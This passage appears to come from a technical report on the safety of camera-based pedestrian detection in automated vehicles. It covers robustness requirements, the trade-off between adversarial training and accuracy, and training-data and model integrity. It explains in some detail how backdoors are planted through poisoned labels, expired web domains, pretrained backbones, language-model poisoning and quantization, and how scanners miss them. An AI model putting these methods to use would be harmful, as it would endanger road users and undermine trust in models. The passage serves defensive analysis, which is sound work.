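| Test images | Permitted change (L∞) | Best certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 2/255 | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 8/255 | 35.49% |
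| TinyImageNet, 200 classes | 1/255 | 28.35% |

These tasks are harder than pedestrian detection in one respect, because they involve more classes, but their images are tiny and the permitted changes are barely visible.

Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, do not expect formal proofs of safety for complex driving systems at this stage. They add that fine-tuning, or further training an existing network for a specific task, invalidates any earlier proof because it changes the weights. A robustness requirement should therefore apply to a particular version of the detector, and the manufacturer should repeat the verification before each update that changes the weights. If a full verification takes weeks, the manufacturer may have to choose between delaying an update and releasing it with weaker evidence.

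### What ISO/IEC 24029 adds

The ISO/IEC 24029 series is about assessing the robustness of neural networks. Mavroyiannos and colleagues began with 886 standards on AI, security and testing and chose the two parts of this series for closer study because they apply directly to neural networks in safety-critical systems.

Part 1, a technical report from 2021, gives background on existing methods. It can help a team decide whether to use statistical tests, attacks or proofs, but it contains no requirements. Part 2 is a methodology for using formal methods. Mavroyiannos and colleagues describe it too broadly, as providing techniques for measuring resistance to disturbances and adversarial attacks. It is useful to a manufacturer that wants to prove a norm-bounded property of a small network, but much less useful to one that tests a large detector with printed panels.

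Neither part specifies which changes the detector must withstand or how much robust accuracy is enough. A supplier could follow the series carefully and correctly prove robustness to a change of 1/255 on a few hundred images, but the proof would provide little evidence of how the detector performs at the crossing.

### From a pixel bound to a collision

The weakest part of the argument, even if the proof is flawless, is the step from a bound on pixel changes to a hazard on the road. A proof of local robustness covers the neighbourhood of one image, normally a test image with a known label, and the vehicle will never see that exact image again. To cover new images, the manufacturer has to argue statistically that its test set represents the streets where the vehicle will drive, which is the same argument it needs for nominal accuracy.

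Per-frame results also do not determine how often the vehicle fails to brake. Suppose a test has 100 approaches to a pedestrian, each ten frames long, and an attack makes the detector miss the pedestrian in 100 of the 1,000 frames. Robust accuracy per frame is then 90%. If the detector misses the pedestrian only in the first frame of each approach, it still reports every pedestrian in time. If it misses the pedestrian in all ten frames of ten approaches, the vehicle fails to brake in those ten approaches. The requirement in the table avoids this problem by counting approaches.

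Some researchers verify properties of the scene instead of pixels. In one competition benchmark, a generator network produces a camera image of a vehicle ahead from its distance and four numbers that describe the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier checks whether the estimate stays close to the true value. Of 21 such properties, α,β-CROWN proved 8 and found counterexamples to 12. Such a proof is closer to what a safety engineer wants to know, but it covers only images the generator can produce, and a generator trained on ordinary streets would not produce an adversarial panel.

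The alternative is to state the requirement for the whole vehicle: with any panel of up to 1 m² beside the road, the vehicle stops before it reaches the pedestrian in at least 99% of approaches. This is much closer to the safety goal and gives the manufacturer more ways to comply, such as adding radar, remembering pedestrians for longer or slowing down near crossings. The detector would not need a level of robustness that no certified network has come close to.

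A vehicle-level requirement also has drawbacks. The camera supplier does not have the vehicle, so it cannot test against the requirement. The requirement can also hide a weak detector. If radar catches every pedestrian that the camera misses, the vehicle passes the test, and nobody finds out about the weakness until the radar fails or someone attacks it too. Test attacks on the whole vehicle may also miss panels that a patient attacker would find, because gradients are easy to compute through a single network but not through tracking, sensor fusion and braking software.

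The manufacturer therefore has good reason to write the main requirement at vehicle level and derive a second one for the detector. The second requirement uses the same threat model, with a lower threshold that reflects what the other sensors contribute. The tester can optimise panels against the detector, where the search is most effective, and then try the strongest ones on the complete vehicle. Norm-bounded proofs are still useful, for instance to detect that an update has made the network more sensitive to small disturbances. Component tests do not replace the vehicle tests. TR 104 066 concentrates on components, and Mavroyiannos and colleagues note that security testing of AI must continue beyond that level.

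## What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

The supplier in the braking example must now build a detector that meets the robustness requirement. The best-studied method is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network during training. This usually lowers nominal accuracy, the accuracy on inputs that nobody has tampered with. The detector may therefore miss fewer pedestrians beside an adversarial panel but more in ordinary scenes.

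### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training searches for weights *θ* that keep the average loss *L* low. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replace this goal with a min-max problem:

min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

Here *x* is an image, *y* its correct label, *S* the set of changes that the threat model allows, and E the average over all images. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the most damaging change to one image, and in the outer minimum, the developer looks for weights that keep the loss low despite that change.

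The training program runs the PGD attack on each image in a batch, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, whose labels stay the same. It runs a new attack on every batch because the weights have changed since the last one. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training step with the usual ten attack steps takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

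PGD only approximates the inner maximum. To test the approximation, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers, so a much stronger attack of the same kind is probably hard to find. They also found that a network needs far more capacity to resist attacks than to classify ordinary images.

### A task in which the two goals conflict

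Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the classifier has to guess it from two kinds of features:

- one strong feature, *x*₁, which equals *y* with probability *p*, for instance 0.95;
- *d* weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean *ηy* and standard deviation 1, where *η* is small.

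In a picture of a pedestrian, the strong feature might be the outline of a body and the weak ones thousands of faint texture cues. A single weak feature carries almost no information, but the average of all of them has a standard deviation of only 1/√*d*. If *η* is 3/√*d*, the average has the correct sign more than 99% of the time, which is more often than the strong feature does.

Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by 2*η*. With 10,000 weak features, *η* is 0.03, so the change is 0.06. This change hardly affects *x*₁, but it moves the mean of every weak feature from *ηy* to −*ηy*, so their average now gives the wrong label more than 99% of the time.

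Under the theorem, a classifier with nominal accuracy of at least 1 − *δ* has robust accuracy of at most *δp*/(1 − *p*). Here *δ* is an error rate and no longer a change to an image. For *p* = 0.95 and *δ* = 0.01, the limit is 0.01 × 0.95/0.05, or 19%.

The bound follows from the inputs on which the two kinds of features disagree. Without an attacker, *x*₁ is wrong in 5% of cases, and the weak features then contradict it. A classifier that follows *x*₁ in these cases makes an error, so a classifier with an error rate of at most 1% can follow it in at most a fifth of them. The attacker creates the same disagreement in the 95% of cases where *x*₁ is right. The classifier cannot distinguish these inputs from the natural ones, so it again follows *x*₁ at most a fifth of the time. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%.

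The limit on robust accuracy rises quickly as nominal accuracy falls. At 96% nominal accuracy the limit is 76%, and a classifier that uses only *x*₁ scores 95% on both nominal and robust accuracy. The conflict is a property of the task, so more data does not remove it.

### Errors near the boundary

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors under attack into two parts:

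robust error = nominal error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly but that a permitted change can push across a decision boundary. One network had a nominal accuracy of 87.0% and a robust accuracy of 44.7% on CIFAR-10 images. Its robust error of 55.3% is therefore the sum of a nominal error of 13.0% and a boundary error of 42.3%.

Their training method, TRADES, has a separate term for each part. The first is the usual loss on the unaltered image. The second, weighted by 1/*λ*, measures how much the network's output differs between the image and its worst altered copy. With a weight of 0.1, the same type of network reached 91.3% nominal and 26.5% robust accuracy. Increasing the weight to 1 lowered nominal accuracy by 4.3 points and raised robust accuracy by 18.2. Increasing it to 5 lowered nominal accuracy by another 5.3 points and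 raised robust accuracy by only 6.0 more.

A developer can thus choose a point on the curve, but the first points of robustness are much cheaper than the later ones.

### Is the conflict inherent?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that real images do not behave like the task constructed by Tsipras and colleagues. They measured the distance between each image and the nearest image of another class. In CIFAR-10, even the closest pair differs by 0.21 in at least one colour value on a scale of 0 to 1, while the usual attack may change each value by at most 0.031. The other three datasets gave similar results after they removed a few duplicate, mislabelled or noisy images.

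If classes are at least 2*r* apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and withstands any change smaller than *r*. Such a change leaves the input less than *r* from its own class and more than *r* from every other. This argument does not apply to the task of Tsipras and colleagues, because its classes overlap.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off arises because current training methods produce networks that generalise poorly. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network resisted attacks on about 93% of the training images but only 43.5% of the test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, raised the robust accuracy of one TRADES network from 48.6% to 52.3% without lowering its nominal accuracy.

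The existence proof assumes we know where all the images of each class lie, including those outside the dataset. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) shows why this matters with a theorem about a family of tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and an algorithm can learn a perfectly accurate one, but the available data are not enough to learn a robust one.

For the braking example, Yang and colleagues probably have the better argument in principle, since a human driver still sees a pedestrian beside a strange poster. But the supplier has to use existing training methods, and these reduce accuracy, whatever the cause.

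### More data and larger networks

Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can improve nominal accuracy when training images are scarce, especially on handwritten digits. As they added images, the benefit shrank, and adversarial training eventually reduced nominal accuracy. Robust accuracy keeps rising with more data and larger networks, but slowly.

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial images and fitted formulas to the results. The formulas predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 modern AI chips. Their best network needed a little over 10²¹ calculations.

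In a small test, people also classified only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because some of the attacks had changed the image so much that its original label no longer fitted. Part of the shortfall in robust accuracy therefore comes from incorrect labels in the test data.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times more data lowered the success rate of attacks by 3.2% on average, and a tenfold larger model lowered it by 13.4%. Some models trained on smaller, carefully selected datasets did better than models trained on much more data. The tests used random noise, masks, inserted objects and changes of style, so they provide little evidence about an attacker who optimises a panel against one particular detector.

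### Current benchmark results

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The table shows its CIFAR-10 results as of April 2026 for attacks that change each colour value by up to 8/255.

| Network | Nominal accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
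| Zhang and colleagues (TRADES) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues (highest robust accuracy) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Accurate and robust networks combined | 95.23% | 68.06% |

On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, the leading entry reaches only 75.22% nominal and 42.66% robust accuracy. Robust accuracy figures like this are upper bounds, because a stronger attack can lower them. One CIFAR-10 entry scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, which would have put it in first place, but an attack designed against its defence reduced that to 73.10%.

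The best robust network's nominal accuracy is only 1.1 points below that of the ordinary network in the table, but this gap appears to understate the accuracy lost to robustness, because the robust network is much larger and had 300 million additional training images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust models with stronger undefended ones. The best undefended CIFAR-10 classifier reaches 99.5%, so the leading robust network makes more than twelve times as many errors on ordinary images.

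Bunzel also compared networks of identical architecture, which better isolates the effect of the training. On ImageNet, a set of larger photographs, 30 robust models were on average 8.5 points less accurate than their undefended counterparts. On CIFAR-100, the average gap for the ten models with an exact counterpart was 14.0 points.

### Results for detectors and driving

Classifier benchmarks test small changes to the whole image, which is a poor model of a panel. *PBCAT* (2025) trains object detectors against patches as well. It measures average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many false boxes it reports. On photographs of people, an undefended detector scored 53.9% under one patch attack but almost 0% against two adversarial clothing patterns. Adversarial training against small pixel changes raised the clothing scores to 30.1% and 17.7% but lowered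 the patch score to 29.9%. Training with patches as well raised the patch score to 58.0%.

A supplier should therefore check that the changes in training match the threat model in the requirement. Otherwise, those changes may reduce nominal accuracy to gain robustness against an attack that nobody will carry out on the road.

Newer methods lose less ordinary accuracy. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) studies networks that match a camera image to a known place, and it allows a loss of at most 5 points of ordinary accuracy. Within that limit, its method, ARAFT, reached 47.3% and 55.3% robust accuracy on two networks, while plain adversarial training produced no usable version. With a 10-point limit, plain adversarial training reached 21.7% and 28.7%, and it overtook ARAFT only after losing 13 to 14 points.

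*AdROD* (2026), a defence for object detection in driving, avoids most of the loss by running an ensemble of networks. It reports nominal accuracy close to the undefended detector's and better than that of adversarially trained detectors. The ensemble needs extra computing time in the vehicle, whereas adversarial training adds none once the network is trained.

Robustness claims need to be tested against adaptive attacks. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, evaluated 11 patch defences on 11 detectors and found that adaptive attacks could substantially bypass them. Defences with complex or random components resisted these attacks relatively well.

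Evidence from complete control tasks is older and less encouraging. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Henzinger, 2022) tested improved training methods on simulated driving, robot navigation and gesture recognition. The loss of nominal accuracy was still about ten times the gain in robustness.

### The break-even share of attacked inputs

Suppose the manufacturer in the braking example can choose between two detectors with the following invented error rates:

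| Detector | Error on ordinary inputs | Error on attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4% | 100% |
| Adversarially trained | 12% | 45% |

If *q* is the share of inputs that an attacker has altered, the two detectors make equally many errors when

4(1 − *q*) + 100*q* = 12(1 − *q*) + 45*q*.

This simplifies to 63*q* = 8, so *q* is about 12.7%. The adversarially trained detector makes fewer errors overall only if attackers alter more than about one input in eight.

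The break-even share depends on the gap between the detectors' error rates on clean inputs and the gap on attacked inputs. If an adaptive attack raised the second detector's error on attacked inputs from 45% to 80%, the share would rise to 8/28, or 28.6%. With the RobustBench figures for Bartoldson and colleagues' network, the share is 1.5% compared with the ordinary network in the table, and 7.3% compared with the best undefended classifier if attacks always defeat that classifier.

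The real share of attacked inputs is probably much lower. In the earlier example of a pattern at one crossing, the fleet met 200 pedestrians a day there and 10 million a year in total. If the pattern stayed up all year, it would affect 0.7% of encounters. If each encounter counts as one input, the standard detector would err on 4.7% of them and the adversarially trained one on 12.2%. Yang and colleagues make the same point about road signs and warn that designers may therefore give up on robustness altogether.

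At the crossing, however, the share is 100%, and the standard detector fails every time. The fleet-wide figure doesn't show this because it averages the harm over millions of people who never pass the panel.

None of the road vehicle standards discussed here gives a value for *q*. Exposure in ISO 26262 and the acceptance criteria in ISO 21448 describe ordinary traffic, and a "high" attack feasibility rating does not correspond to a number of attacks per year.

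A better standard could not easily fill the gap, because attackers choose *q* and have more reason to attack if the manufacturer installs the standard detector. A year without attacks is weak evidence about what will happen once somebody publishes a pattern that works. The manufacturer can still calculate the break-even share and then argue whether attacks could plausibly exceed it.

### Errors of different severity

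The calculation counts every error equally, but some are much more dangerous than others. *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021) distinguishes transient errors at isolated inputs, conditional errors in a limited group of situations, and systematic errors that affect all inputs.

An error on an attacked input can do more harm than an ordinary one, because the tracking software can bridge a transient error but an adversarial panel can suppress detection for longer. If it does *w* times as much harm, the break-even share of attacked inputs is 8/(8 + 55*w*), which falls from 12.7% at *w* = 1 to 1.4% at *w* = 10. With the 0.7% share from the crossing example, the adversarially trained detector is the better choice once *w* exceeds about 20.

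The severity of errors can also be a reason against adversarial training. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) reports research in which adversarial training widened the differences in accuracy between classes or groups of data. In the invented example, average error on ordinary inputs rises by 8 points. If pedestrians at dusk made up a tenth of the inputs and all the additional errors fell on them, the detector's error rate for them would rise from 4% to 84%. The supplier should therefore report nominal accuracy separately for each group that matters to safety, such as children, wheelchair users and people at night.

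Standard detection scores also combine errors of different severity. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes attacks that break one correct box into several fragments. Average precision drops sharply because the fragments count as false detections, but the detector still reports that something is there, so a vehicle would probably brake.

### Adding a robust channel

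The manufacturer could run the standard and adversarially trained detectors together and brake if either reports a pedestrian. Suppose all the errors in the invented table are missed pedestrians. The combination misses someone only when both detectors do, so it misses at most 4% on ordinary inputs and at most 45% on attacked ones. It never misses more pedestrians than the better detector, whatever the value of *q*, so the break-even share no longer matters. The 45% is only as reliable as the attacks used to measure it, and how far the combination's miss rates fall below these limits depends on how often both detectors miss the same pedestrian.

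Some existing systems combine a robust model with a second model. The combined network in the RobustBench table joins a robust classifier to an accurate one and scores higher than the ordinary network on both measures. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes DetectorGuard, which adapts a robust image classifier to protect an ordinary detector against patches that hide objects. DetectorGuard lowers performance on ordinary images by less than 1%, but its guarantee covers only objects it can certify and patches within its threat model.

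With a second channel, much of the accuracy lost to robustness appears as false alarms instead of missed pedestrians. If the standard detector causes one unnecessary stop per 10,000 km and the robust one causes three, the combination may cause up to four, each risking a rear-end collision. To limit this risk, the vehicle could slow from 50 to 30 km/h when only the robust channel reports a pedestrian. On the braking assumptions used earlier, this would shorten its stopping distance from about 21 m to 9 m and give it more time to confirm the detection before braking fully.

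## Integrity of training data and pretrained models

Adversarial training prepares a detector for inputs that an attacker alters after training. It does not help if somebody has tampered with the training images or the starting weights, because the training program uses both without checking them. In the braking example, an attacker could plant a backdoor that makes the detector miss any pedestrian beside a chosen object, and the supplier's ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal it.

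### From the test drive to the vehicle

Suppliers usually build a detector on a *backbone*, the large front part of a network, which converts an image into features such as edges and shapes. Another organisation has typically trained the backbone on millions of general images. The supplier adds a smaller part that turns the features into bounding boxes, fine-tunes the network on street scenes, compresses it for the vehicle's computer and installs it.

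ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025) divides a learned component's lifecycle into nine stages and lists specific integrity threats in five of them. The table applies the same idea to the braking example.

| Step | What someone can alter | Who has the opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Objects in the scene, or the stored images | Anyone who knows the test route; staff with access to the storage |
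| Labelling | The boxes and classes, or the images themselves | The contractor's annotators |
| Public dataset | Images on the websites that the dataset links to | Whoever controls those websites |
| Pretrained backbone | The weights | The publisher, or somebody who replaces the file on the server |
| Fine-tuning | The training program, its settings or the mix of data | Staff, the cloud provider, authors of software libraries |
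| Compression | How the weights are rounded | The author of the conversion tool |
| Deployment | The weights file in an update or in the vehicle | Anyone who gets past the update protection |

ETSI notes that careless collection can also degrade data by accident, but this usually affects the detector differently from deliberate tampering. A tired annotator forgets bounding boxes in all sorts of scenes, and most of these errors average out in training. If a malicious annotator leaves out the same number of boxes, but always beside the same object, the detector learns to miss whatever appears next to that object.

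### Tampering by a labelling contractor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated a backdoor attack on a detector for US traffic signs. The researchers pasted a yellow square, about the size of a sticky note, onto stop signs in the training images and labelled those signs as speed limits. The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained on clean data, so a customer who checked only accuracy would probably have accepted it. The researchers also stuck a real note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

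In that experiment the attacker controlled the whole training process. Han, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, assumed a weaker attacker, an annotation company that can alter a small share of the data and does not know which type of network the customer will train. Their trigger was two traffic cones close together beside the lane boundary, one upright and one lying down. They moved the labelled lane boundary in the poisoned images so that it pointed in the wrong direction.

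Researchers trained four types of lane detector on 3,626 images, of which they had poisoned between 20 and 100 to plant a backdoor triggered by cones. They then measured the angle between the correct direction of travel and the predicted one. When the cones were in the picture, clean networks were off by 0.8° to 3.1° on average, and the backdoored networks by 18.5° to 25.7°. Without the cones, the backdoored networks were as accurate as the clean ones. Poisoning 20 images, or 0.55% of the set, had almost as much effect as poisoning 100.

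A second version of the attack passes a manual check of the labels. Training programs usually shrink camera images before passing them to the network, and common shrinking methods give more weight to some pixels than to others. Han and colleagues changed the pixels so that the full-size image looked normal and matched its label, while the shrunken one showed a road bending the other way, with the cones in place. The backdoored networks were off by 21.3° to 34.9°.

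In a road test of a backdoor attack on lane detection, one vehicle mistook a right-hand bend for a left-hand one and drove into trees. Wooderson and colleagues cite this work as a demonstration that such attacks are practical. This evidence is limited, because the reported angles come from only 50 triggered images for each network and the physical tests are individual demonstrations. A follow-up, *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), used mud spots of any shape, on the road or the lens, as the trigger. Such spots could also appear without an attacker, and the manufacturer might then mistake the backdoor for a weakness in dirty conditions.

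Both studies concern lane markings. The equivalent in the braking example would be to delete the pedestrian's box wherever the trigger is present. A missing box is probably easier to overlook than a misplaced line.

### Images from public websites

Many large image datasets are lists of web links with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, noticed that some links lead to domains whose registration has expired. Anyone who buys such a domain can send different images to everyone who downloads the dataset later. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its about 408 million images.

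The researchers tested the effect on their own copy of the dataset and left the public one unchanged. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the set, and trained a model on it. The attack made the model assign a chosen image to the wrong class in 60% of cases. This attack is weaker than a backdoor, which has to work on any image that contains the trigger. For backdoors, the researchers cite earlier work in which poisoning 0.001% of a dataset was enough.

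To find out whether anyone still downloads these datasets, the researchers bought several of the expired domains and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also checked two of the datasets for signs that someone had already carried out the attack and found none.

A carmaker is unlikely to train a pedestrian detector directly on such data, but the data can reach the vehicle through a backbone that someone else trained on it.

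### How many poisoned examples are enough

Early studies usually measured the attacker's effort as the share of training data poisoned, which suggests that larger datasets are safer. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Some of the training documents contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

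With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size tested produced gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned an existing model. Further training on clean text weakened the backdoor somewhat.

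These results concern language models, and there are reasons to doubt that the number 250 applies to perception. The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens (word fragments), so each contained hundreds of gibberish tokens to learn from. An image with one missing box gives a model much less to learn from. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour that has little to do with the content of the text. Han and colleagues' result with 20 images suggests that a small number of poisoned samples can be enough in perception too, but they used only one dataset, so they could not test whether the number stays the same as the data grow.

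If the finding carries over, spot checks protect a large dataset poorly. Suppose the supplier has 10 million labelled images, 250 of them poisoned, and an inspector examines 10,000 at random. The chance that the sample contains at least one poisoned image is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 22%. With a sample of 100,000 images, it rises to about 92%. To detect the poisoning, the inspector would also have to recognise a poisoned image on sight. If the attacker had to poison 0.1% of the images, the smaller sample would contain about ten poisoned images.

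### Backdoors that survive fine-tuning

A backdoor in a downloaded backbone can survive fine-tuning. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of their backdoored network to recognise Swedish signs, using only clean images. Its accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network that never had a backdoor. Amplifying the neurons that respond to the trigger before releasing the network lowered accuracy to 45.1% on signs with the trigger and 68.3% on ordinary signs.

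The Swedish network kept the original early layers, where the backdoor was. Fine-tuning every layer used to be a better defence. One older attack fell from a success rate of 99% to 0% under those conditions, according to Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, who designed an attack to withstand it. The attacker proceeds in three steps:

1. The attacker fine-tunes several copies of a clean backbone on data similar to what the victim will use, then searches for a trigger that has no effect on the original but works on the copies.
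2. The attacker trains the backbone on the victim's likely task and on the backdoor at the same time.
3. The attacker trains it again to ignore the trigger, and publishes it.

The published backbone behaves normally even when the trigger is present, but fine-tuning it on clean data reactivates the backdoor. In one test, the attacker prepared the backbone with one collection of aerial images and the victim fine-tuned it on another. The fine-tuned network classified 94.1% of triggered images as "parking lot", the attacker's chosen class, and was 89.0% accurate on ordinary images.

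To use this attack in the braking example, the attacker has to guess the victim's task and collect suitable data, although neither is difficult for a pedestrian detector. The attacker also has to add the trigger pattern digitally across the whole image, which nobody can do from the roadside. The experiments covered image classification, not detection.

Backdoors in pretrained models can survive fine-tuning on clean data. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025), a backdoor in CLIP, a widely used backbone trained on images and captions, still succeeded in 94.17% of cases on average after the model was fine-tuned on 30,000 clean images. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes a trigger chosen so that ordinary fine-tuning strengthens the backdoor instead of erasing it, but this result covers only language models.

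### Backdoors that appear after compression

Developers usually train a network with 32-bit numbers and convert it to 8-bit numbers for the vehicle, because the smaller network runs faster and needs less memory. This conversion, called quantization, rounds every weight to one of 256 values. The rounded network behaves slightly differently, and an attacker can prepare the original weights so that the rounding activates a backdoor. In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026), the success rate of such a backdoor in an image classifier was negligible at 32 bits and rose sharply after conversion to 8 bits.

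The conversion tool can also insert the backdoor itself. Suppose a weight is 0.437 and the permitted values are 0.43 and 0.44. Ordinary rounding gives 0.44, but 0.43 is also close, and a network has millions of weights to round. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) describes a tool that chooses how to round them so that together they create a backdoor. The original 32-bit network has no backdoor, so an audit of the training data and the trained weights would find nothing.

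ETSI's nine stages do not include compression, and its report finds only generic security issues in the software build. The two attacks suggest that a supplier should treat compression as a separate stage with its own threats. Evidence from the 32-bit network does not automatically apply to the 8-bit one in the vehicle.

### What the controls prove

A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from a file. If a single pixel in an image changes, so does the hash, and with a modern method nobody can practically construct a second file with the same hash. Matching hashes therefore show that a file has not changed since someone first computed its hash, but not that the file was good at that time.

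Hashes help only if people check them. Carlini and colleagues found that two older face datasets included hashes, but that nearly all third-party download tools ignored them. Strict checking also rejects usable images, because websites resize and re-encode images for harmless reasons. About 183 million images in LAION-400M had changed noticeably within roughly nine months, so a user who insisted on matching hashes would have lost at least 45% of the dataset. A supplier can avoid this loss with its own recordings by computing the hashes in the test vehicle, before the images go to a contractor.

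A *digital signature* links a file to its publisher. The publisher signs the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which proves that the holder of the secret key released exactly this file. Gu and colleagues showed why a hash alone is not enough for models. Of the 39 models linked from a popular collection in 2017, 22 had no hash. Another had a hash that did not match the file, and none of its 24 user comments mentioned the mismatch. The collection's list was also an editable web page, so an attacker could have added a backdoored model with a correct hash.

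*Model signing* applies signatures to all the files that make up a model. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released version 1.0 of a tool for this purpose in 2025. A signature shows who released the model but does not show that the model has not been compromised. An attacker can sign a backdoored backbone with their own key, and an honest publisher can unknowingly train a model on poisoned images and then sign it.

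*Dataset versioning* stores every state of a dataset and records each change, so the supplier can prove which images and labels went into a particular training run. Versioning doesn't detect dishonest annotators, but if one is discovered and the supplier has also recorded who labelled each image, it can find that annotator's work, remove it and retrain.

A *bill of materials* lists the parts of a product. SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats for software, now also cover models and datasets, so a supplier can record which backbone a detector was built from and which data it was trained on. When somebody reports a backdoor in a public backbone, the manufacturer can look up which vehicles contain a model derived from it. The list depends on what its author reports, and a reader cannot tell from the list alone whether an entry is missing or false.

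*Build provenance* is a signed record of the inputs and program used to produce an output. The computer system that did the work generates the record, which makes it stronger evidence than a bill of materials that developers fill in by hand. SLSA, a framework for software supply chains, sets increasing levels of protection for such records. For a detector, the record would contain the hashes of the dataset and backbone, and the versions of the training code and conversion tool. It does not show that the inputs were harmless. Outsiders also usually cannot confirm the record by repeating the training, since two runs rarely give identical weights.

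*Backdoor scanning* is the only one of these controls that examines the model's behaviour. One well-known method, Neural Cleanse, searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign every image to a given class, and raises an alarm if one class needs an unusually small pattern. The comparison needs several classes, because with only "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", both pattern sizes are equally far from their median and neither can stand out. Han and colleagues could not apply the method to lane detection, because lane detectors do not output classes. They tried two other defences, and neither removed the backdoor.

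Jin and colleagues tested seven defences against their attack. Six either failed to remove the backdoor reliably without a large loss of accuracy or stopped working after clean fine-tuning. The seventh worked, but only for CLIP models. *Quantization Blindspots* (Pandey and Ye, 2025) tested five scanning methods on classifiers with a simple backdoor. Together the methods had a detection rate of 20%, which fell to zero after the classifiers were converted to 8 bits, although the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time. The study is small and covers one type of attack, but the result is worrying for suppliers concerned about backdoors that appear only after compression, because scanning the 32-bit version cannot find them.

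At a detection rate of 20%, a negative scan provides almost no evidence that a model is clean. If one in 100 downloaded backbones has a backdoor and the scanner never raises a false alarm, a negative result lowers the probability of a backdoor only from 1% to 0.80%. Some researchers therefore examine the inputs in service instead of the model. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) hides more and more of an image and raises an alarm if the backbone's output changes abruptly.

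The table compares the controls against four of the attacks.

| Control | Malicious annotator | Expired web domain | Backdoored backbone from its publisher | Tampered conversion tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | No, unless the annotator altered the image after hashing | Yes, if the user checks it | No | Only if an official hash of the tool exists |
| Signature | No | Only if the dataset's maintainer signed the image hashes | No, but it identifies the publisher | Only if the attacker replaced the official tool |
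| Dataset versioning | Helps to remove the images afterwards | Helps to remove the images afterwards | No | No |
| Bill of materials | Helps to find affected models | Helps to find affected models | Helps to find affected models | Only if it lists the tool |
| Build provenance | No | Shows which images the training used | Shows the inputs, if the publisher's system is trustworthy | Identifies the tool and its version |
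| Backdoor scanning | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable, and useless on the 32-bit network |

No control in the table stops a malicious annotator. Organisational measures are more useful, such as having two companies label the same images and investigating every disagreement. That would expose the wrong labels in Han and colleagues' first attack. The supplier could counter the second attack by having annotators label each image at the size the network receives.

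### Supplier duties under ISO/SAE 21434

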